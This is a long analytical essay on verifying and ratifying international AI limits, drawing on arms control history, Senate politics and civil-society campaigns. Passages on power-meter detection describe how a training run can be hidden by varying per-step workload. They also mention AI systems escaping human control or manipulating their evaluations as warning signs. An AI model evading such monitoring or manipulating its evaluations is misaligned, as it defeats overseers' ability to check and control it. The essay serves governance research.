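Rivals seldom let inspectors in, even when inspections could detect cheating. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains this with a model in which one state may arm itself and another may monitor it. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much else that the monitoring state would rather exploit the information, by attacking or by arming more effectively, than keep the agreement. Without this conflict between transparency and security, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat. When the conflict is severe, no level of inspection satisfies both sides.

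Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's most striking case. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had hidden his weapons programmes. The same office protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, and American officials took this as a sign of guilt. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this conflict between transparency and security there would have been no war in 2003. That is a bold claim, because some American leaders wanted Saddam gone for other reasons too, but the conflict does explain why Iraq kept obstructing inspectors after it had suspended its programmes.

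Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without any inspections, because battleships took years to build and spies could easily see them under construction. They reached no such agreement on armies or aircraft. Britain refused the necessary inspections partly because they would have exposed the weakness of its forces, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". American and Soviet talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, once satellites let each side count the other's silos without inspections.

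Mobile missiles were harder to count. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The 1987 treaty allowed narrower inspections. At one factory, the negotiators agreed to use a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others.

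Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, examined 24 weapons technologies to see which ones create this problem. They asked how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. They also asked how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which determines how many other secrets inspectors might see.

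| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles: fewest obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with little or restricted inspection |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspection | Cyber and anti-satellite weapons: almost no agreements |

Coe and Vaynman call the last combination the "dead zone" and expect AI to fall into it, because military and civilian AI systems may differ only in their code, and both armies and companies will use AI for almost everything. This is a good argument against a treaty that bans military AI and permits civilian AI. It applies less well to a limit on all large training runs, because inspectors would not have to determine what a model was for. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the 1930s: governments could have verified a ban on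 all motor vehicles more easily than a ban on military ones, but they would have lost civilian cars and lorries too. A general limit on AI training would likewise be easier to verify, but states would have to give up more to accept it.

### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

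A year after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet government set up an agency called Biopreparat to run a secret weapons programme. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) estimates in *Biological Weapons* that Soviet biological warfare employed between 25,000 and 32,000 people at its peak. About half of Biopreparat's staff worked on cures and antidotes, which made the agency look more civilian.

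In 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk. The Soviet government blamed infected meat, while American officials suspected a weapons laboratory. According to documents published by the National Security Archive, some scientists doubted the American accusation, partly because even a laboratory leak could have come from defensive research, which the Biological Weapons Convention permits. The Jamestown Foundation reported that President Boris Yeltsin later admitted that an accident at a military laboratory had caused the outbreak. The first senior insider to expose the Soviet biological weapons programme, institute director Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989, sixteen years after the programme began. By then, a response could hardly have undone what the Soviet Union had gained by cheating.

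Inspectors might not have done much better, since a plant that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that the system would fail to catch cheats and would expose defence and commercial secrets. The subject returned to the agenda only in 2022, when members broke what an Italian ambassador, quoted by CBW Events, called a "21-year-old deadlock".

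A working group has since discussed compliance and verification, among other things. It had five negotiating days left after its August 2026 session, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Those days run from 7 to 11 December, before a review conference in 2027.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, by contrast, requires members to declare their weapons and many of their chemical plants, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check the declarations. The convention sorts chemicals into three lists according to their danger and commercial uses, and applies the strictest rules to those with almost no peaceful purpose. By 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons.

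Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of a site that another has not declared. The accused state cannot refuse, but it may cover equipment, log off computers and negotiate which rooms inspectors enter. Vaynman and Volpe attribute such limits partly to the chemical industry, which wanted to protect its trade secrets. In the convention's first 25 years no member requested a challenge inspection, perhaps because an accuser would look foolish if inspectors found nothing.

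The OPCW has been much better at checking states' declarations than at finding hidden weapons. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up some 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used the nerve agent sarin in 2017. The comparison with biological weapons also somewhat overstates the effect of inspection, because many members would probably have complied anyway. By 1993 the Cold War was over and the large armies had lost interest in chemical weapons.

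### What inspectors would check in AI

Ideally, an agreement would restrict AI systems according to how dangerous they are. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) think the science of AI safety is too immature for that, so they use the amount of computing in a training run as a substitute. One advantage is that large-scale computing needs thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive, use a lot of electricity and come from a handful of manufacturers.

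Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from RAND, set out four things that inspectors would have to establish:

- Developers produced their declared models with the data, code and training they reported.
- The models really got the results reported for them in safety evaluations.
- Known data centres did no other large-scale work.
- Nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

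Even an honestly conducted evaluation does not prove that a model is safe. Inspectors can confirm that the model scored below a limit on a test of biological weapons knowledge, for example, but someone still has to show that the limit is set at the right level.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways of checking compliance. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, national intelligence and interviews with staff. Governments could use these with little preparation, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Defectors exposed Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, but only after many years, and even its managers were not cleared to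 know about the most important decisions. The technical methods could eventually be more reliable, but states could probably get around them until engineers have done much more research.

A power meter is one of the simplest tools for checking whether a rival is training AI. In a typical large training run, thousands of chips alternate about once a second between intense calculation and exchanging results, so their power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm. Answering users' questions produces no such rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested a method that tracks this rhythm even when its speed changes. In simulations with five-minute recordings, the method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs that nobody had tried to hide, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent.

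They then tried eight ways of hiding a run. Only one, drastically varying the amount of work in each step, defeated the method. It hid the training in up to 73 per cent of the five-minute recordings, but over a whole day the method still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs. In small-scale training, this disguise also required roughly two to four times as much computing to get an equally good model.

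A detection rate of 87 per cent is well above the 63 per cent in the two-state example, and a day is short compared with a training run that lasts months. But nobody has tested the method on a real data centre, it works only where there is a meter, and other work with a similar rhythm can set it off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. An alarm would therefore justify closer inspection but would not prove cheating. Too many false alarms would undermine the agreement, because a state has less reason to comply if its rivals may punish it anyway.

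A major advantage of the meter is that, like the missile sensor of 1987, it can let inspectors check something narrow without seeing the rest of the facility. An inspector with access to the chips themselves might learn a company's training methods, steal a model or see what the armed forces use the model for.

### The draft superintelligence agreement

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft agreement in November 2025 that combines many of these methods. MIRI, an American organisation, believes superintelligence built with anything like today's techniques could wipe out humanity. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for smaller runs above 10²². Governments would search for existing chips using sales records, compulsory declarations, electricity data and intelligence, and would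 track new ones from the factory. The halt could last for decades, until researchers had years of success in solving problems of control and agreed that their methods worked.

A rough calculation shows why the draft allows no more than 16 H100 chips together outside monitored sites. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its maximum, 16 chips would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. A thousand would need about a month, and 10,000 about three days.

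Secret projects are therefore a serious problem. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, find that satellites can reliably detect data centres with at least 10,000 H100s or their equivalent, mainly because of their large cooling plants. A data centre with 1,000 chips needs the same sort of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. A site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, the smallest that satellites can reliably detect, could break the draft's main limit in three days.

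These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state is hiding one, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for after a more thorough search. Intelligence agencies may do better than the public research behind these estimates. But a thorough search would mean visiting suspicious buildings, some of which would be military bases or the agencies' own computing centres, and the visits could expose secrets. The United States withdrew its "anytime, anywhere" inspection proposal in the 1980s because of a similar risk.

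Scher and colleagues reply that large secret state facilities probably did not exist when they wrote, which is a reason to start early. New chips are also much easier to track than old ones because few factories can make them. Tracking new chips would stop the hidden stock from growing, but the chips already in it could still train a dangerous model.

Better algorithms would make the limits less effective each year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and nobody would have to report the training run. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, improved efficiency by about as much as two years of ordinary progress.

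The draft therefore bans research that would lead towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. Its supporters think this is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and look for unfamiliar methods in the smaller training runs that remain legal. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible mechanisms, some aimed at covert projects, but ranks them only by informal judgement.

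The restrictions on research are the least convincing part of the plan. A researcher can work out a new algorithm at home, without the cooling plant that a large data center needs. Monitoring the small number of experts will also help less if AI systems can do the research, which Scher and colleagues expect would make limits on hardware less effective too. And a government that monitors scientists for decades could misuse that power. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, but think a race to superintelligence carries a greater risk of tyranny.

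Even perfect verification would not give the leading states a reason to join. Scher and colleagues accept that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to stop. They expect this to change once leaders understand that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, and argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction should be enough to persuade them. But a government that thinks the risk is tiny is in the deadlock described earlier, which inspections would not resolve.

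Verification would matter more to governments that worry about AI but fear being cheated. Baker and colleagues observe that lawmakers in both countries have backed away from stricter rules for fear of falling behind. Tested inspection methods would at least weaken the argument that the other side would cheat. But they would not stop a state from breaking the agreement openly, and because the draft would leave most chips in place, that state could start training at once. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might give other states a decade or more to react, but the world would also lose much of the useful AI that runs on those chips.

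### Commitments that need little checking

More modest promises avoid most of these difficulties. A state that hides an AI incident may avoid some embarrassment, but it does not gain a lead in the technology. Suppose that exchanging incident reports is worth 10 to each state, and that receiving reports while hiding one's own is worth 11. If a state caught hiding incidents is excluded from the exchange and gets nothing, a 10 per cent chance of detection is enough to make reporting the better choice. Victims may also report an incident themselves, as Hugging Face did in July 2026. Governments could therefore agree on incident reporting first, without waiting for power meters or tamper-proof chips.

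Vaynman and Volpe also suggest regulating how states use technologies in the dead zone rather than whether they possess them. Harmful behaviour is easier to observe than a capability, but other states can respond only after the damage is done. That delay may be tolerable for a cyberattack, but a response would be useless against an AI system that had already escaped human control.

Wagman proposes a middle option in which governments would agree on warning signs, such as AI systems doing more AI research by themselves or trying harder to manipulate their evaluations, and would slow or pause development when those signs appeared. States would give up less than under a permanent limit, but many of the signs would first appear inside companies, so a rival government would need far more access than it does for incident reports.

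Even the MIRI draft includes a staged plan starting with transparency and confidence-building, but its supporters warn against staying at that stage for long, because the number of chips keeps growing and states may start building secret facilities. An early agreement would be more useful if it also let governments practise verification. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes with companies and AI safety institutes, and independent teams that try to defeat the verification equipment. A civilian data centre would be a sensible place to start because it holds fewer military secrets.

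Such practice could matter if political change suddenly made a larger agreement possible. In a recent book on arms control, Vaynman argues that changes of leadership and social unrest can create openings for agreement between adversaries. Adversaries that already had informal understandings tend to choose agreements with light monitoring, while those that expected deception need intensive verification. The United States and China look more like the second kind, at least on frontier AI, and they would have little time to design an inspection system once an opening came.

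## Legislators: consent, veto and initiative

A US president who agreed a verifiable limit on AI with China would still need approval at home. Under the Constitution, two-thirds of the senators present must consent to a treaty, so 34 of the 100 can always block one. Many other governments can win approval more easily because they control a majority in parliament, but they too may need laws or money that only legislators can provide.

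### Bargaining at two tables

In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, the political scientist Robert Putnam (1988) compared a national leader to someone playing at two tables. Foreign governments sit at one, and the legislators, officials and interest groups whose support the leader needs at home sit at the other. A deal has to succeed at both. The people at home can only accept or reject it, because any change reopens the talks abroad. Putnam called the set of possible international agreements that would win approval at home the "win-set".

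Suppose the United States and China are negotiating over how many inspections a year each will allow at its data centres. China's leaders would accept up to 30. A simple majority of senators would accept any treaty with at least 20, so under majority rule the two sides could settle anywhere between 20 and 30. The two-thirds rule gives the deciding vote to a more suspicious senator. If that senator insists on at least 26, the two sides could still settle between 26 and 30, which is closer to what the Americans want. If the senator insists on at least 35, no deal is possible, even though China and most of the Senate would accept a treaty with 25 inspections.

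The US Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles after the First World War, although President Woodrow Wilson had negotiated it and the other main victors had approved it. Putnam notes that some Americans thought it too harsh on the defeated powers and others too lenient.

A small win-set can also help a negotiator, who can truthfully say that further concessions would be rejected at home. During the Panama Canal talks in the 1970s, the US Secretary of State repeatedly warned the Panamanians that the treaty had to be acceptable to at least 67 senators. But if both sides have small win-sets, there may be no deal both can accept. Foreign governments may also doubt that the Americans can deliver what they promise. Putnam calls it involuntary defection when a government breaks its word because it can't get approval at home. Inspections don't protect against this, because the government isn't cheating.

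The win-set, the range of agreements that could be ratified at home, depends on what people expect to happen without an agreement. Putnam expects large, self-sufficient countries like the United States to make fewer agreements and bargain harder over them, because most of their citizens lose little if talks fail. A senator who expects America to win the AI race safely has little reason to accept an imperfect treaty, while one who expects a disaster has much more.

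Putnam also argues that a divided country can be easier to deal with than a united one. For example, 45 per cent of legislators might want a treaty against the misuse of AI but prefer no treaty to a limit on training. Another 45 per cent might want a limit on training but prefer no treaty to one on misuse alone. If the remaining 10 per cent would accept either, both treaties beat no treaty by 55 to 45, which gives the negotiators two options. This works only under majority rule. In the US Senate, neither treaty would get the two-thirds it needs.

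Foreign pressure sometimes helps a leader overcome opposition at home. At the 1978 Bonn summit, West Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies, and President Jimmy Carter promised to let American oil prices rise to world levels. Nearly all of the package took effect. Putnam found that a powerful minority inside each government already wanted the policy foreigners were demanding. American officials occasionally invited other governments to press them harder on oil imports. Putnam thinks these minorities would probably have lost without the summit, and that foreign pressure would have achieved little without their support.

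### When legislators make promises more credible

Legislators can make an agreement harder to reach, but they may also make it more dependable, as the political scientist Lisa Martin argued in *Democratic Commitments* (2000). Ambitious agreements usually need legislators to approve money or new laws, so other governments have reason to doubt a promise that legislators had no part in. If legislators take part early and through regular procedures, the government learns what it can deliver, and foreign governments can see how much support the agreement has.

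Some of Martin's evidence comes from the European Union. Denmark's parliament instructs ministers before they negotiate in Brussels, which makes the country an awkward negotiating partner, but Denmark had one of the best records of putting the EU's single-market rules into national law. Martin also disputed the common view that American presidents use executive agreements mostly to get around the Senate.

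A strict parliament may do no more than stop ministers from promising anything the country wouldn't have done anyway. Its involvement would then help foreign governments predict what Denmark will do, without changing what Denmark does. Such predictions are still useful to a rival deciding whether to slow its own AI development.

### Two votes in the Senate

The US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, but rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in October 1999 by 51 to 48. President Bill Clinton had asked it to approve both treaties. Republicans controlled the Senate by almost the same margin both times, with Trent Lott as their leader and Jesse Helms, who opposed both treaties, as chair of the Foreign Relations Committee.

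American chemical manufacturers wanted the United States to join the Chemical Weapons Convention. They had helped to design its inspections, and their trade association warned that they could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the country stayed out, because members would restrict trade in some chemicals with non-members. The armed forces would give up little by joining, since Congress had ordered them in 1985 to destroy most of the old stockpile, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the convention. A Republican president, George H. W. Bush, had signed it in January 1993.

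Even so, the administration had to postpone a vote in September 1996 when Bob Dole, the Republican candidate for president, raised objections. By the following April the election was over and there was a deadline, because the convention would take effect on 29 April 1997 with or without the United States. A country that stayed out would have no say in how it worked. Dole now endorsed the convention, and Lott voted for it after Clinton promised in writing to withdraw if other members used it to spread chemical weapons technology. All 45 Democrats voted in favour, as did 29 Republicans, five days before the deadline.

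The Senate attached 28 conditions to its consent, one of which barred inspectors from taking samples out of the country for analysis. The 1998 law implementing the convention went further and let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. Clinton thus won the vote partly by weakening the inspections that gave other countries assurance, and any other member could point to the American example.

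No industry supported the test ban, and military advice was divided. The Joint Chiefs supported it, but six former defence secretaries opposed it, and the directors of the nuclear weapons laboratories could not assure senators that computer simulations would fully replace tests. Newspapers reported that the CIA could not reliably detect very small explosions. Rejection also had no immediate consequences, because the treaty could not enter into force until 44 named countries had ratified it, and several were far from doing so.

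Helms refused for two years to hold hearings on the treaty. The Democrats demanded a vote, and at the end of September 1999 Lott suddenly offered to hold one within about two weeks. They accepted, then realised that they would lose. The schedule left hardly any time to negotiate conditions with hesitant Republicans, as Clinton had done in 1997. Clinton asked for a postponement, and 62 senators signed a letter supporting a delay, but Senate rules allowed a few determined opponents to block it. Only four Republicans voted for the treaty.

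We can't tell from two votes which of these differences mattered most. The treaties also differed in what they required of the United States, which was already giving up its chemical weapons but planned to keep its nuclear ones. A limit on frontier AI looks more like the test ban in this respect. Its drafters could copy two features of the chemical treaty, a start date that doesn't depend on any one country and trade restrictions that make it expensive to stay out. But a treaty that took effect without the United States or China would do little about the main danger.

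### Why hawks pay less

Clinton was a Democrat, and *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) argues that more dovish presidents can get arms control approved but have to concede more in return. This differs from the common claim that only a leader with a tough reputation can make peace with a rival, as Richard Nixon did when he visited China in 1972.

Their explanation is that most senators know less than the president about whether a rival can be trusted. Suppose senators think there is a 60 per cent chance that the rival will keep the agreement. A moderately hawkish president would cut weapons only if the rival could be trusted, so that president's signature gives senators good reason to think it can. A dovish president might want to cut weapons even if the rival could not be trusted, so that president's signature gives senators little evidence, and they still think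 there is a 40 per cent chance of being cheated.

A dovish president therefore needs an endorsement from a senator who is a defence expert and known to be hard to please. The senator can ask for something in return, usually more military spending in areas the treaty does not cover. The endorsement remains informative even if everyone knows the president made concessions to get it, because the senator would demand more to endorse an unsafe deal. In the model of Kreps and colleagues, very hawkish presidents get nothing approved because they won't offer enough to reach a deal.

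To test the argument, they compared two pairs of nuclear agreements with Moscow. In each pair, one agreement came from a Republican president and the other from a Democrat, and the terms were broadly similar.

| Agreement | President | Main concession at home | Result in the Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Nixon (Republican) | A submarine and a bomber programme the administration already wanted | Approved, 88–2 |
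| SALT II, 1979 | Carter (Democrat) | Growth in the defence budget of about 4 per cent instead of 3 | No vote |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | George W. Bush (Republican) | Almost none | Approved unanimously |
| New START, 2010 | Obama (Democrat) | $85 billion over ten years to modernise nuclear forces | Approved, 71–26 |

Carter's key senator was Sam Nunn, a Democrat who wanted the defence budget to grow by 4 to 5 per cent a year. Carter announced an increase of about 4 per cent on 12 December 1979. Later that month the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Carter gave up on the vote. Barack Obama spent months seeking the support of the Republican Jon Kyl, who refused. Obama then won over another Republican, Bob Corker, with the same package.

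The $85 billion overstates the price, because Obama accepted that some modernisation was necessary. Kreps and colleagues do not estimate an average premium, and two pairs of cases would be too few to do so. The pairs are also not perfectly matched. The Moscow Treaty relied on inspections that the Senate had already approved, whereas New START contained new ones, which gave senators more to question. Russia had also invaded Georgia between the two treaties.

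A simpler explanation for the pattern is that Democrats tend to vote for arms control whoever is president, so a Republican president starts with half the votes. Kreps and colleagues accept that it is hard to tell a senator's party loyalty from hawkishness. On either explanation, a president with a record of toughness towards China would probably get an AI agreement through the Senate more easily than one who had campaigned for a slowdown.

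Winning senators' consent with more defence spending might be harder for an AI agreement, though. Moscow did not object when Carter and Obama offered to spend more on defence. If senators demanded more money for military AI in return for accepting a limit on civilian models, China might decide that the limit was no longer safe.

### Agreements that avoid the Senate

A president can avoid the two-thirds vote by making an executive agreement, which binds the United States internationally but is not a treaty under the Constitution. Some executive agreements go to both houses of Congress for approval by simple majority, as one part of SALT I did. Others rest on the president's own authority. Kreps and colleagues expect polarisation to make this route more attractive to Democratic presidents, since it increases what they must concede to win Senate votes.

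A president can easily abandon an agreement that a predecessor made alone. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016 without a Senate vote. Donald Trump left it in 2020, Joe Biden rejoined in 2021, and the United States left again in January 2026. Senate consent does not fully prevent this, because presidents have also withdrawn from Senate-approved treaties on their own. In 2002, George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the Senate had approved by 88 votes to 2 under Richard Nixon.

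A treaty that has won 67 votes in the Senate usually has support in both parties, and any laws passed to carry it out remain in force until Congress repeals them. The legal scholar Julian Nyarko found in a 2019 study that American treaties lasted longer than executive agreements approved by Congress. This may be partly because presidents use treaties for the promises they most expect to last.

An executive agreement could probably cover governments' exchange of AI incident reports. It would be a weak basis for a limit on AI training, because a president generally can't impose new duties on American companies without authority from Congress, even after promising a foreign government to do so.

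### Legislators who act first

Legislators can set the terms before the diplomats have finished, as the US Senate did with the Byrd-Hagel resolution before Kyoto. They can also push a reluctant government towards an agreement. In 1992 Congress passed a law that stopped American nuclear tests for nine months, allowed only a few after that, and banned them from October 1996 unless another country tested. President George H. W. Bush disliked the restriction but signed the spending bill that contained it. The law gave the negotiators of the test ban a strong argument, because the United States had already stopped testing. In 1999 the Senate rejected the treaty that would have made the ban permanent.

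Parliamentarians for Global Action, an international network of legislators, campaigned in the 1980s to turn the partial nuclear test ban of 1963 into a complete one. Under the 1963 treaty, a third of the members could force a conference on amending it. Enough governments agreed to do so, and the conference met in January 1991. But any amendment needed American, British and Soviet consent, and the United States and the United Kingdom were opposed, so getting the proposal onto the agenda was not enough to get it adopted.

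The Inter-Parliamentary Union, which brings together most of the world's national parliaments, adopted a non-binding resolution on AI in October 2024. Such networks are probably most useful for spreading model laws and helping legislators question their own ministers.

Legislators can also take the initiative by holding hearings. In early December 2026, members of both parties questioned Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, about the diversion of its chips to China. Huang said he had been unaware of it, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The members were not discussing a treaty, but any limit on frontier AI would depend on knowing where the chips are. A legislature can compel a company to answer questions that foreign inspectors could not ask.

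State legislators who sponsored AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois have appealed directly to the leading AI companies, calling on them to agree among themselves to pace the development of more powerful models, with independent verification, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*. Such an agreement would not need a treaty, but it would have no legal force.

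### The American bills of 2026

By early December 2026 Congress had several serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, but had enacted none of them.

The Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft from June, was the first to take shape. Its fourth part covers international cooperation, among other subjects, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The House Democrats' commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes how, seven weeks later, members of both parties introduced the part on frontier oversight as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The bill called for independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. It was also meant to prevent a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

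The agent incidents that became public in July added to the pressure on Congress but did not lead to floor votes. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing their leaders for a vote on another bill. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that almost no time was left to pass anything before the November elections.

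On 13 September, Senator Adam Schiff of California asked in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) whether Congress was "asleep at the wheel". Less than three months later, he introduced the MONITOR Act. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November and a discussion draft soon afterwards. Lori Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act without its previous Republican co-leader, Jay Obernolte.

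| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan (Democrat) | Has independent bodies evaluate models; sets no binding federal safety standards | Not enacted |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (Democrat) | Requires government approval before release | Introduced 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Puts government evaluators inside companies; sets safety standards; makes developers liable | Discussion draft |
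| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Prohibits superintelligence and pauses advanced development | Introduced in September, not enacted |

The first three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act as a floor that states can build on. The proposed ban goes much further. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026) reported that it would also outlaw systems with certain traits that might lead to superintelligence. In September, senators expected neither the ban nor two rival proposals to advance, according to *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI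 kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The powers Hashim and colleagues describe in the three regulatory bills are domestic, but one could matter a great deal to a foreign government. The SAFE AI Act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. With that law in place, a president could promise China a slower pace and enforce it without going back to Congress. Without the law, such a promise would depend on new legislation or the companies' goodwill.

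A power to set limits does not oblige the government to use it, and a later administration could relax any limits it set. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. If the law slowed American companies regardless of what China did, the United States would also be making a concession it could have traded for something in return. The 1992 nuclear testing law avoided this by allowing tests to resume if another country tested, and an AI law could make its limits conditional in the same way.

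All of these proposals lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them in a Congress controlled by Democrats. Democrats may be able to pass a regulatory bill through both houses, but President Trump could veto it, and any treaty would still need many Republican votes in the Senate.

### ControlAI and the value of a signature

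Staff of ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, meet members of parliament one at a time, explain the risk of superintelligence and ask them to support a public statement calling for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. By December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians from several parties had supported it, including the former defence secretary Des Browne.

That is a considerable achievement on a subject few politicians had discussed three years earlier, but the signatories still number fewer than a tenth of the members of the two houses at Westminster, and some of them sit in other British legislatures. The Labour government said in July 2024 that it would seek to legislate on the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. ControlAI's founder, Miotti, was still urging governments to act in September 2026, when he published *Governments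 Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*.

Legislators can sign a statement much more easily than they can vote against their party. In Britain the government controls most of the parliamentary timetable, so supporters cannot easily force a vote on a bill that ministers don't want. In the case of the American test ban, 62 senators signed a letter asking for a delay and did not get one. An amendment that ministers had to accept or a law that a company had to obey would be a better sign of progress than signatures. The campaign may still have made such a law more likely, because legislators who have taken a public position have some reason to defend it when a bill is introduced.

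### Who has to approve in China

The Standing Committee of China's legislature, the National People's Congress, formally approves important treaties, but in practice the leaders of the Communist Party decide first. They have to satisfy people in the party, the ministries and the armed forces. Putnam also counts this kind of approval as ratification in a two-level game, and gives the example of Japan in 1930, where the military had a special role in approving a naval treaty.

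China's leaders can therefore be more confident than an American president that a deal they sign will be ratified. They also find it harder to claim that a hostile legislature limits what they can agree to. On Martin's argument, the weakness of this arrangement is that foreign governments see very little of the debate, so they learn less from the Standing Committee's approval about how firmly the country supports an agreement. The same few leaders could also reverse that approval.

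Ratification still lets China wait for other states. China and the United States signed the test ban on the same day in 1996, and neither has ratified it. China's Standing Committee approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in December 1996, but China completed its ratification only on 25 April 1997, the day after the US Senate's vote.

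## Civil society: how campaigns change what governments do

Nobody has yet persuaded governments to negotiate a treaty limiting frontier AI. Campaigners did persuade them to negotiate a ban on anti-personnel mines, which 122 governments signed in December 1997, fourteen months after Canada proposed it. Much of the pressure on those governments came from civil society, meaning the organisations that people form outside government and business, such as charities, churches and scientific societies.

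Campaigners have five main ways of influencing governments:

- They can set the agenda, by getting officials to treat something as a problem they ought to deal with.
- They can supply expertise and draft text, which small foreign ministries often lack.
- They can stigmatise a practice, so that a government or company that continues it damages its reputation.
- They can raise the electoral cost of refusing to act.
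- Once there is an agreement, they can monitor whether governments keep it.

Companies use most of the same methods to prevent or shape an agreement, and usually have more money.

### How norms spread

In political science, a norm is a shared standard of how states ought to behave. The best-known account of how norms spread, published by Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink in 1998, has three stages. First, committed individuals try to win over a few governments. One such person was Henry Dunant, a Swiss businessman who saw the wounded at the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped found the Red Cross. If enough governments agree, the norm passes a tipping point and a "cascade" begins. Other governments then join quickly, even without pressure from their own citizens, because they care about their standing among other states. Finally, the norm becomes a habit that hardly anyone questions,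 like sparing medics in war.

Women's suffrage followed this pattern. The first twenty states took from 1848 to 1930 to adopt it, and some 48 more did so in the next twenty years.

Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point for a norm at roughly a third of the world's states, though they admitted that nobody could explain why norms tip when they do. They also thought some states were critical, because the norm would fail in its purpose without them. For AI, the critical states are the United States and China, and winning them over is much harder than winning over a third of the world's states.

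### Who chooses the causes

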